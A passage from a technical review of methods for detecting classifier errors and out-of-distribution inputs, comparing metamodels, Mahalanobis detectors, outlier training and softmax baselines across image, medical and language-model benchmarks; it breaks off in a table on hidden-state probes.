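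The final metamodel scored 0.008 higher than the softmax score on unknowns, almost entirely because of normal noise. Its training data did not include normal noise but did include uniform noise, which looks similar. The only other source missing from the training data was notMNIST, where the metamodel scored slightly below the softmax score. Oberdiek and colleagues recommend training on uniform noise because it is easy to generate. But when uniform noise was the only unknown in the training data, their metamodel did worse than the softmax score on all three sources of real images.

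The precision-recall areas for errors are less reliable than these figures, because the paper gives 95.56% for entropy in two tables and 35.83% in a third for what appears to be the same test.

### Distance to the class means in each layer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, also combine signals from several layers, but they measure how far an image's activations lie from those of the known classes. For each layer, they average the training images' activations by class to get a mean μ_c, and compute one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. If f(x) is the layer's activation vector for a new image, its confidence score is

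M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each activation normally varies. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with variances of 1 and 100. An image that differs from the nearest mean by 3 in the first activation has a squared distance of 9, while one that differs by 10 in the second has a squared distance of only 1, because differences of that size are common there.

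Lee and colleagues also alter each image slightly in the direction that raises its score, because this separates known from unknown images better. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each layer's score and adds up the weighted scores. The detector is therefore a white-box metamodel, but it is trained on labels for whether an image is known or unknown, not whether a prediction is right or wrong.

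Computing the class means requires no unknown images, but tuning the layer weights and the size of the alteration does. In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues tuned both on 1,000 known images and 1,000 images from the unknown dataset they also used for testing. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers (SVHN) as the unknowns, the detection rate at 5% false alarms was 32.5% for the softmax score, 54.5% for the distance in the last layer alone (which requires no tuning), and 96.4% for the full detector.

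#### Tuning without the test outliers

Lee and colleagues recognised that users may have no unknown images to tune on. They repeated the tests with adversarial images, which they made from known ones with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss. The table shows detection rates at 5% false alarms for the ResNet:

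| Known data | Unknown images | Softmax score | Tuned on the test's kind of unknown | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 44.7% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 20.4% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

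The paper says that the method can be tuned on known samples alone "while maintaining its performance". This is roughly true for Tiny ImageNet and LSUN with CIFAR-10, and for a network trained on house numbers, which lost at most 4.3 percentage points. It is false for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, whose detection rate for house numbers fell by more than half. The detector still beat the softmax score in every case. ODIN, which also has settings to tune, caught 12.2% of the house numbers in the CIFAR-100 test with adversarial tuning, compared with 20.3% for the softmax score.

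A metamodel trained to detect one kind of abnormal input can do worse than chance on another. Lee and colleagues tested a logistic regression that combined the density of training images near the input's activations with the maximum softmax probability. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, it detected images from an iterated version of FGSM with an AUROC of 0.82 when it was trained on images of that kind. When it was trained on single-step FGSM images instead, its AUROC on the iterated attack was 0.16, so it usually rated attacked images as safer than normal ones. The Mahalanobis detector, also trained on single-step images, had an AUROC of 0.99 on the iterated attack.

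### Testing on an unseen source

The large differences in Lee and colleagues' table show a problem with evaluation. If the examples of unknown classes used for tuning and testing come from the same dataset, a metamodel can do well by learning what is peculiar to that dataset. An operator who already had 1,000 examples of an unknown class could also train the classifier to recognize that class.

Leave-one-source-out testing measures how well a metamodel detects unknown inputs from sources it wasn't trained on. A researcher trains the metamodel on all but one of several sources of unknown inputs, chooses every setting and threshold without the remaining source, and then tests on that source. The researcher repeats this for each source and should report the worst result as well as the average. The sources have to differ substantially, because Gaussian noise is a weak test of a metamodel trained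 on uniform noise.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a stricter variant called OD-test, in which the detector learns from only one unknown source. It uses three datasets at a time:

1. The base classifier learns from the first dataset, which defines the known classes.
2. The detector fits its threshold and other settings to separate known images from those of a second dataset.
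3. The test measures how accurately the detector separates new known images from those of a third dataset.

Each method was tested on 308 combinations of datasets, with known and unknown inputs equally weighted so that random guessing scores 50%. The clearest failure was a neural network trained directly on images to separate the first dataset from the second. Its accuracy was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but averaged 68% when the unknown images came from a third. ODIN did best on high-dimensional images, but its average was still below 80%. In general, testing with only two datasets most overestimated the methods that had the most freedom to fit the second dataset.

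The 68% result does not apply directly to metamodels, because that network received the raw image instead of the base classifier's signals. Accuracy is also a stricter measure than AUROC, because a threshold chosen on one unknown source can be wrong for another even when the scores rank the inputs well.

Shafaei and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis detector, but Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) ran a similar test on it in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, measuring AUROC. Its results varied widely with the dataset used for tuning, and no dataset was best for every target. Tuning on similar photographs or on noise helped most in detecting resized Tiny ImageNet images. For clothing from Fashion-MNIST, the best tuning datasets were MNIST and notMNIST, which also contain small greyscale images of single objects.

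Even tuning a detector on the same source as the test unknowns did not always make it better than an untuned score. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and food photographs as the unknowns, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.67 after tuning on food photographs, while the softmax score reached 0.84 without tuning.

Techapanurak and colleagues also found a black frame, two pixels wide, around the cropped Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images that many studies had downloaded. ODIN's AUROC for cropped Tiny ImageNet on the same DenseNet was 0.94 with the frame and 0.89 without it. Part of a detector's score can therefore come from an artifact of how the images were prepared. Leaving one source out does not help if the other sources have the same artifact.

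### A better classifier as the alternative

The effort spent on a metamodel could instead go into improving the classifier. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. Accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.95 across the usual small benchmarks. That figure mixes easy and hard datasets, and an easy dataset would raise both accuracy and AUROC for any method. A comparison on ImageNet avoids this problem because it tests all the networks on the same images. The correlation there was 0.63 for unknown classes very different from the known ones and 0.88 for similar ones, and it was almost perfect within the ResNet family.

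Vaze and colleagues then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and softened labels, and replaced the maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit. Like the precision of the Dirichlet metamodel, the maximum logit reflects the overall size of the outputs, which the softmax removes. Images from unknown classes tend to produce smaller activations and so smaller logits. Smaller activations also shrink gradients, which may be why the gradient norm did slightly worse than the softmax score on all three kinds of unknown image in the digit experiment.

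The table compares these changes with ARPL+CS, a specialised method that learns, for each class, a point representing everything outside it and generates substitutes for unknown images. None of the methods learned from real unknown images. The first column uses six known and four unknown classes from CIFAR-10, and the second uses 20 known and 180 unknown classes from Tiny ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Average of six benchmarks |
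|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, as earlier papers reported it | 0.677 | 0.577 | 0.790 |
| Softmax score, improved training | 0.901 | 0.827 | 0.928 |
| Maximum logit, improved training | 0.936 | 0.830 | 0.946 |
| ARPL+CS, as first reported | 0.910 | 0.782 | 0.930 |
| ARPL+CS, improved training | 0.939 | 0.825 | 0.945 |

Better training raised the average by 0.14, and switching to logits raised it by another 0.02. ARPL+CS lost its advantage once both methods used the improved training. Vaze and colleagues did not test metamodels that learn from errors, so a metamodel might still improve on the maximum logit. But when a metamodel beats the softmax score of a poorly trained classifier, the gain may be no larger than better training would have given.

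The same paper introduces a harder set of tests, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, in which known and unknown classes are of one kind, such as bird species. For birds, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.88 when the unknown species shared few visible attributes with the known ones and 0.79 when they shared many. A simpler version of ARPL scored 0.84 and 0.76, but on ImageNet it did better than the maximum logit by about 0.01. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) presents a later method with an AUROC one to two percentage points above Vaze and colleagues' results on birds, cars and aircraft, so specialised methods can still improve detection.

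Shafaei and colleagues had concluded the opposite about accuracy, because several scores worked better on a VGG network than on a ResNet that classified images better. Their evidence that the ResNet classified better is weak. They list accuracies only for the datasets' training portions, where the ResNet averages 95.1% and the VGG 91.8%. Tiny ImageNet accounts for the whole difference, and the VGG is slightly ahead on the other five datasets. They also took unknown images from other datasets, where traces of image processing can affect detection more than how well the classifier has learned its classes.

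### Detectors trained on outliers in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers usually divide detectors into post-hoc methods, which leave the trained classifier unchanged, and methods based on Outlier Exposure, which retrain it with outlier images. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) places the softmax score, ODIN, energy, the Mahalanobis detector and its successor Mahalanobis++ in the first group. The second includes the original Outlier Exposure, its energy-based version, and newer methods such as POEM, MixOE and DivOE. A post-hoc detector can still use outliers, as Lee and colleagues did to set their layer weights. The 2026 paper's CIFAR-10 tests use five outlier sets, but two are the cropped and resized versions of LSUN, so an average over the five counts one source twice.

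Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested outlier training on unseen sources. The base classifier is a small ResNet that sorts photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy". The outliers for training are 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a varied collection of photographs, and the tests use cars, textures and flowers from other datasets. The table gives AUROC:

| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
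|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | none | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score | none | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | none | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier Exposure | 1,600 images | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 1,600 images | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class for outliers | 1,600 images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| WOODS | the same images, mixed with leaves, without labels | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |

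The softmax score did worse than chance on cars and flowers, even though the classifier's average accuracy per class was 93%, so high accuracy on known classes does not guarantee good rejection. The energy score did not help, although, like the maximum logit, it keeps information about the size of the logits. The third row shows that changing the output layer can help a great deal without any outliers. WOODS, which learns from the kind of unlabelled mixture that Franc and colleagues recommended, did no better on flowers than separate outputs alone.

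Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it uses labelled outliers. But Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning use the same labelled images, and none of the three methods has examples from the test sources, so it seems fair to rank the extra class first. Its near-perfect scores are much higher than the 68% that Shafaei and colleagues found for direct training on outliers. One likely reason is that the known images are all close-ups of apple leaves, so a classifier can learn to reject everything else. Another is that the ResNet was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains classes that overlap with the car dataset. Vaze and colleagues avoided ImageNet pretraining for this reason when they tested on the car dataset. Shah does not test on a leaf disease absent from training, which would be harder to detect.

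Outlier training can also reduce the classifier's accuracy. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Outlier Exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of new classes from most sources, though not of MNIST digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. The training makes the classifier less certain on a wide range of images, which can include altered images of known classes. A separate metamodel trained on the same outliers would not change the classifier's predictions, but it might reject many of those altered images, including ones that the classifier gets right.

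## Large benchmarks in which the softmax score held its place

Most of the gains described so far come from papers that introduce a detector and whose authors ran the baselines themselves. Two other groups compared existing detectors without proposing a new one. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, used six image datasets and several kinds of shift between training and test data. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, used six medical datasets. Both groups concluded that no alternative consistently beat the maximum softmax probability across the full range of tests, although a learned or feature-based detector was clearly better in some of them.

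### Risk-coverage curves

Jaeger and colleagues evaluate each detector as part of a system that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. To draw a risk-coverage curve, a researcher accepts the test inputs one at a time, from most to least confident, and records the risk at each step. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

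This example reuses the ten inputs from the first section, now sorted from highest to lowest confidence. Inputs from unknown classes count as errors because any prediction for them is wrong.

| Inputs accepted | Latest input | Errors accepted | Risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | correct | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | unknown class | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
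| 4 | correct | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | correct | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | correct | 1 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 7 | wrong | 2 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 8 | correct | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | unknown class | 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 10 | wrong | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The AURC is the average of the ten risks, 0.222. Even a perfect ranking would score 0.113, because the system has to accept all four errors to reach full coverage. For a large test set and a classifier with accuracy a, the lowest possible AURC is 1 − a + a ln a.

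#### How accuracy can reverse a ranking

As the first section showed, AUROC can fall when a classifier improves. If the classifier gets the last input in the table right and all scores stay the same, AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.62. But AURC improves from 0.222 to 0.212, because the risk at full coverage falls from 40% to 30%.

The same thing happened to ConfidNet, the network that estimates the probability of the true class. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and averages the softmax outputs. On CIFAR-100, with AURC multiplied by 1,000, the results were:

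| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Lowest possible AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 0.889 | 72.7 | 39.3 |
| Softmax score, Monte Carlo dropout | 75.5% | 0.875 | 67.0 | 32.8 |

ConfidNet had the highest AUROC of the twelve methods on this test but ranked only sixth by AURC. Dropout had a better AURC than ConfidNet only because its classifier was more accurate. After subtracting the lowest AURC possible at each classifier's accuracy, ConfidNet has 33.4 and dropout 34.2, where lower is better.

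Bernhardt and colleagues reject risk-coverage curves and use AUROC instead, because an ensemble of several networks is usually more accurate than one network, so its curve can be lower even if its confidence score is no better at detecting errors. AURC is still the better measure for choosing between complete systems, where what matters is how many errors get through. If the aim is to add a warning signal to a classifier that will not change, the set of errors to find is fixed and AUROC is a fair comparison.

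#### Generalised risk

AURC also gives very confident errors a lot of weight. An error accepted first raises the risk in every row of the table and adds 0.29 to the average, while an error accepted last adds 0.01. In a test set of 10,000 inputs, the most confident error would count about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking. A few mislabelled test images that the classifier got right could therefore change the result noticeably.

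Traub and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2024. Generalised risk divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, instead of by the number accepted. It is the share of all inputs that receive an accepted wrong answer. The area under this curve, AUGRC, is 0.15 for the ten inputs. The most confident error now counts only twice as much as one in the middle. For a large test set, counting pairs of inputs gives

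AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + (1 − a)²/2

The second term depends only on accuracy. For a fixed classifier, AUGRC therefore always ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC, while AURC may not. When the classifiers differ, AUGRC still takes their accuracy into account. For the CIFAR-100 comparison, the formula gives about 57 for ConfidNet and 53 for dropout, again multiplied by 1,000, so dropout stays ahead.

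### Six datasets and four kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues call their benchmark FD-Shifts. Its tests go well beyond the small photographs on which most detectors were developed:

| Dataset | Images | Shifts tested |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | house numbers | held-out digits, other datasets |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | corruption, other datasets |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | corruption, unseen sub-classes, other datasets |
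| BREEDS | ImageNet photographs in broad classes | unseen sub-classes |
| iWildCam | animals caught by camera traps | new cameras, held-out animals |
| CAMELYON | tissue with or without a tumour | another hospital |

The corruptions are 15 alterations, such as noise and blur, each applied at five levels of severity. An unseen sub-class might be a new breed of a known animal, which the classifier can still label correctly. Jaeger and colleagues put images from new cameras and hospitals in the same category. Held-out digits and animals are new classes from the same dataset as the known ones, while images from another dataset may also differ in subject and style.

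The tests with new classes exclude misclassified images of known classes, so flagging such an image does not count as a false alarm, whereas it did in the network intrusion tests.

The researchers tested twelve scores on convolutional networks. Eight need no learned detector: the maximum softmax probability, the entropy, the maximum logit, and five computed from 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. Of the methods behind the other four, only ConfidNet trains a second model on a finished classifier. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an extra "reservation" output that represents uncertainty about the other classes. It supplies two scores, the reservation itself and the softmax score of the resulting classifier, averaged over dropout passes. DeVries and Taylor's method trains the classifier to produce a confidence value along with its prediction.

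A second set of tests used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. These tests included the Mahalanobis distance in the network's internal representation but none of the learned scores.

### Results on the convolutional networks

The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. Most values are averages over five training runs, but the CAMELYON values average ten because results varied so much, and the BREEDS values average two.

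| Test | Softmax | Softmax, Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers, reservation | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No shift* | | | | | |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
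| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 7.27 |
| *Known classes, shifted* | | | | | |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
| CAMELYON, another hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 | 282 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen sub-classes | 230 | 217 | 232 | 376 | 241 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| *New classes* | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images | 226 | 226 | 224 | 243 | 226 |
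| CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet images | 321 | 318 | 285 | 291 | 338 |

The learned scores perform inconsistently. The reservation score is the best on unshifted CAMELYON images but much worse than the softmax score on images from another hospital. ConfidNet's AURC (lower is better) is more than twice the softmax score's on iWildCam but half of it on CAMELYON. The softmax score is rarely the best, but it never does as badly as the learned scores do at their worst.

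Jaeger and colleagues describe the softmax score as the best method overall, but they count the dropout version as a softmax baseline too, although it required 50 passes through the network for each image. ConfidNet does better than the ordinary softmax score on ten of the 23 tests and worse on 12, with one tie. It does worse than the dropout version on ten of the 12 tests that contain only known classes, and both exceptions are CAMELYON tests.

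They also write that the softmax baselines were best or close to best on every test without new classes. CAMELYON is an exception. ConfidNet's AUROC there was 0.956, compared with 0.892 for the softmax score, although the classifiers behind both scores had the same accuracy, 94.0%. ConfidNet leaves its classifier's predictions unchanged, so the gain cannot come from an easier set of errors.

#### The choice of classifier

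Replacing the convolutional network with the pretrained transformer reduced the softmax score's AURC on CIFAR-100 from 70.2 to 14.2. No change of detector reduced it by nearly as much. Most of the reduction came from accuracy, which rose from 75.1% to 91.6%, while AUROC rose only from 0.874 to 0.903. The exception was iWildCam, where the transformer was less accurate and AURC increased from 62.3 to 86.1.

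Monte Carlo dropout was also less dependable on the transformer. On images from another hospital, its AURC was 304, compared with 62.5 for the ordinary softmax score. The two scores came from classifiers trained with different settings, and the one with dropout classified 60.5% of these images correctly, compared with 83.4% for the other.

#### Where distance in feature space won

The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the softmax score on every test with known classes only. On tests with new classes, it did better on eight of 11. The table gives AURC for the transformer, multiplied by 1,000:

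| Test | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no shift | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen sub-classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| iWildCam, held-out animals | 267 | 360 |
| SVHN, held-out digits | 147 | 124 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet images | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-10, with SVHN images | 404 | 410 |
| SVHN, with CIFAR-10 images | 52.7 | 48.8 |

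Some of these gains are larger than they look, because even a perfect ranking has a high AURC when the test pool consists mostly of new classes. For the held-out digits, the minimum AURC is about 107, so the Mahalanobis distance closes more than half of the gap between the softmax score and a perfect ranking.

Jaeger and colleagues write that on new classes similar to the known ones, such detectors were best only on SVHN. But in their own table, the Mahalanobis distance also comes first when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 serve as each other's new classes. It fails on iWildCam, however, so the advantage does not extend to every set of similar classes. And in a system that receives both new classes and unfamiliar versions of known ones, the gain on new classes would come with losses on the unfamiliar versions.

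The benchmark also bears on the claim that epistemic uncertainty should reveal new classes. Jaeger and colleagues computed the mutual information between dropout passes, a quantity the Dirichlet metamodel also uses. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown house numbers, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.904. The average entropy, which is supposed to measure ambiguity instead, reached 0.962.

#### Thresholds under shift

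A good ranking does not guarantee a usable threshold. For ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues used validation images to set thresholds so that the error rate among accepted images should stay below 15%. On unshifted test images, the limit held to within a negligible margin, but it began to fail on corrupted ones. Even a stricter statistical guarantee may not hold when the test data have changed. The softmax score can fail in the same way, because its threshold also has to be set on data that may not resemble later inputs.

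### Nine scores on medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues asked a narrower question. They looked only at misclassification detection, on datasets with very different sizes and error rates:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Performance of the basic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | colon tissue | 9 | 83.8% accuracy |
| TissueMNIST | kidney cells | 8 | 66.3% accuracy |
| OrganAMNIST | abdominal CT scans | 11 | 90.2% accuracy |
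| BUSI | breast ultrasound | 3 | 74.0% accuracy |
| RSNA | chest X-rays, pneumonia or not | 2 | 0.871 AUROC |
| EyePACS | retinas, sight-threatening disease or not | 2 | 0.899 AUROC |

The AUROC in the last two rows measures how well the classifier finds disease, not how well a detector finds errors.

Three of the nine methods, the softmax score, Doctor and Trust Score, derive a score from one trained network's outputs or features. Trust Score does this by comparing distances to the nearest classes. ConfidNet trains an additional network. Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and SWAG approximate a range of plausible weights for one classifier and average its predictions over that range. SWAG does this by collecting weights visited during training. The other two methods are an ensemble of three networks and DUQ, a classifier that replaces the softmax with distances to class centres.

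Bernhardt and colleagues used the same architecture for all classifiers on a given dataset and trained them all with dropout, although only the Monte Carlo method used dropout at test time. They introduced this control because other papers compare a dropout method with a softmax score from a network trained without dropout, so a gain could come from the training rather than the score.

No method consistently outperformed the softmax score on either AUROC or the share of errors missed when a detector flags 20% of correct predictions. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but did not consistently improve error detection. Trust Score did well on some datasets and significantly worse on TissueMNIST and RSNA, where the classes were less clearly separated in the network's internal representation, which would make distances to them less informative.

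Three details limit the result. Bernhardt and colleagues did not fine-tune ConfidNet's copy of the classifier, a step that accounted for part of its published gain. They repeated the comparison with two more network designs, but left out ConfidNet, SWAG and DUQ because of the computation they require. BUSI has only 780 images, and the classifier makes about 40 errors on the fifth used for testing, too few to separate methods that perform similarly.

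The study describes its task as "in-domain", but PathMNIST's training and test images come from different clinical centres, so the softmax score held up in at least one case with a realistic change of source. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a 20% false-alarm rate it still missed many errors on most of them, so it was not good enough to rely on alone.

### Why papers that propose detectors report better results

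The benchmarks and the original papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. FD-Shifts largely reproduces the gains in AUROC that ConfidNet's developers reported. The table compares AUROC for the softmax score and ConfidNet on classifiers of equal accuracy:

| Dataset | Corbière and colleagues | FD-Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.912 to 0.921 | 0.937 to 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.859 to 0.872 | 0.873 to 0.889 |
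| SVHN | 0.929 to 0.932 | 0.929 to 0.929 |

On iWildCam, ConfidNet's AUROC was 0.708, compared with 0.891 for the softmax score. Shorter training may partly explain the gap, because Jaeger and colleagues trained ConfidNet for only eight epochs there, against 220 on CIFAR. But they trained it for just four epochs on CAMELYON, where it did very well. If a developer had tested on only one of these two datasets, the choice could have determined whether they reported a large success or published nothing.

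#### Baselines with and without tuning

Small differences in how researchers compute the softmax score can be mistaken for the benefit of another method. Computers often store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent values very close to 1. If the top logit leads the others by 18 for one input and by 30 for another, both maximum probabilities round to exactly 1, so the score cannot rank one input above the other.

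Rounding often removes information from the softmax scores of very accurate classifiers. On the CIFAR-10 transformer, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.859 for the softmax score at 32-bit precision and 0.949 at 64-bit precision. A metamodel that takes the logits as input would keep this information, so it could appear to beat the softmax score by 0.09 without learning anything beyond what the classifier's original output already contained. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax at 64-bit precision or first dividing the logits by a suitable temperature.

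The softmax score can also benefit from being paired with a more accurate classifier. In FD-Shifts, each method used a classifier trained with or without dropout, whichever did better on validation images. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score used a network without dropout, at 75.1% accuracy, and ConfidNet used one with dropout, at 73.3%. This difference explains the softmax score's better AURC in the table, 70.2 against 72.7 (lower is better). On a dropout network with the same accuracy as ConfidNet's, the softmax score's AURC was 77.4.

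Both comparisons are legitimate. A team free to choose its training method would do better to train without dropout and use the softmax score, while a team that already had the dropout network would do better to add ConfidNet. Papers that propose metamodels usually address the case where the network is already trained, and the main result of FD-Shifts concerns the case where the training method is still open.

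#### What "consistently" requires

Both benchmarks test whether any method wins across very different datasets. This is a sensible test for a default choice, but a demanding one, because a detector that was better on five datasets and worse on the sixth would fail it. The softmax score may therefore not be the best choice for a particular classifier. A hospital with data like CAMELYON's could reasonably choose ConfidNet after comparing it with the softmax score on its own images. Bernhardt and colleagues also advise testing a detector on the intended task before deployment.

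### The metamodels that were left out

Neither benchmark includes the white-box metamodel of Chen and colleagues, the Dirichlet metamodel or RED, and no detector in either combines probes or distances from several hidden layers. Neither group trained classifiers on deliberately corrupted labels, the condition in which probes had their largest advantage. The benchmarks are therefore strong evidence about ConfidNet but weaker evidence about metamodels in general.

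Including the others would have required a different division of the data. FD-Shifts reserves 1,000 images per dataset for validation. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy makes about 60 errors on them, and a metamodel with many inputs could easily overfit to so few examples. Reserving 10,000 images, as Chen and colleagues did, would have either lowered the accuracy of every classifier in the comparison or given the metamodel data that the other methods lacked.

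Results in earlier sections suggest that probes would not have changed the outcome on unshifted CIFAR-10, where they tied with the softmax score. CAMELYON would be a more interesting test, because the last hidden layer alone gave ConfidNet useful information there.

### Medical and transformer benchmarks since 2025

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical datasets, dividing the test images into shifted images of known kinds, unknown images similar to the known ones, and very different unknown images. Findings from large benchmarks of natural photographs did not carry over to these medical images. A detector's lead on CIFAR or ImageNet is therefore a poor reason to choose it for a clinic, even when the task is to find out-of-distribution inputs rather than errors.

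*FailCatcher* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark closer to the two from 2022. It combines a software toolkit with tests of medical classifiers under distribution shift. Three of its eight internal datasets also appear in the study by Bernhardt and colleagues. Its external tests include abdominal CT scans from another collection, skin images from another centre, and tissue patches unlike anything the colon classifier was trained on.

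Steinmetz and colleagues compare the softmax score, with and without recalibration, to the maximum logit, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and averages over altered copies of an image. They also measure the distance to an image's nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation, and in one version they weight the features by their SHAP values. Another score combines standardised versions of several of the others. They test nothing comparable to ConfidNet or a probe metamodel, so the gap left in 2022 remains. They report AUROC, AURC and AUGRC together, so readers can see whether a method's lead depends on the measure.

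Kalita and Singh report that no single score dominated across settings in this benchmark, a less favourable result for the softmax score than the one Jaeger and colleagues reported. In Kalita and Singh's own tests, the softmax score outperformed their consistency score on clean images, including with vision transformers.

Shin and Kim found gains over the softmax score on ImageNet networks, and Lafon and colleagues found them on vision-language models. Both groups were testing detectors they had developed themselves, as ConfidNet's developers were in 2019. Neither of the 2022 benchmarks includes a vision-language model, so they can't be used to check Lafon and colleagues' result.

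## Error detectors on the hidden states of language models

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question with a letter works much like a classifier, because it assigns each letter a probability. A model that answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Connecticut chooses from a much larger set, but a grader can still mark the answer right or wrong. Either way, the probability of the answer can serve as a confidence score, and a probe on the model's hidden states can serve as a metamodel. The probe usually predicts directly whether the answer is correct, whereas the image-classifier probes predicted the class of the image.

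Such a probe usually detects errors better than the answer's probability does, sometimes by a wide margin, when the new questions come from the dataset it was trained on. In the main test on other datasets, most of this advantage disappeared.

### Training the probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes with token probabilities on ten datasets, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they took four steps:

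1. They had the model answer up to 10,000 training questions in its own words, always choosing the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).
2. They marked each answer right or wrong, leaving out refusals.
3. They recorded the activations h of one layer at one token.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), to these records.

They used validation questions to choose the layer, and middle to later layers usually worked best. The choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer.

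A common probability score takes the lowest probability among the tokens. Over the whole response, the lowest might belong to "iconic", which has nothing to do with the capital. Restricting the score to the exact answer also improved it, raising its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.74. The probe's AUROC is therefore 0.11 higher when both methods use the exact answer, but 0.26 higher when only the probe does.

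For open questions, Orgad and colleagues located the exact answer by searching the response for the reference answer. If they didn't find it, they had a language model extract the answer. The search therefore located most correct answers, and the language model extracted most errors. This difference could have made the choice of token depend on whether the answer was correct. In actual use there is no reference answer, so a language model would have to extract every answer.

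### Results on the training dataset

Each cell gives two AUROCs, first for the lowest answer-token probability and then for the probe at the last token of the exact answer. HotpotQA questions require combining facts, Math contains word problems, and Winobias questions require identifying which of two people a pronoun refers to.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
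|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.83 |
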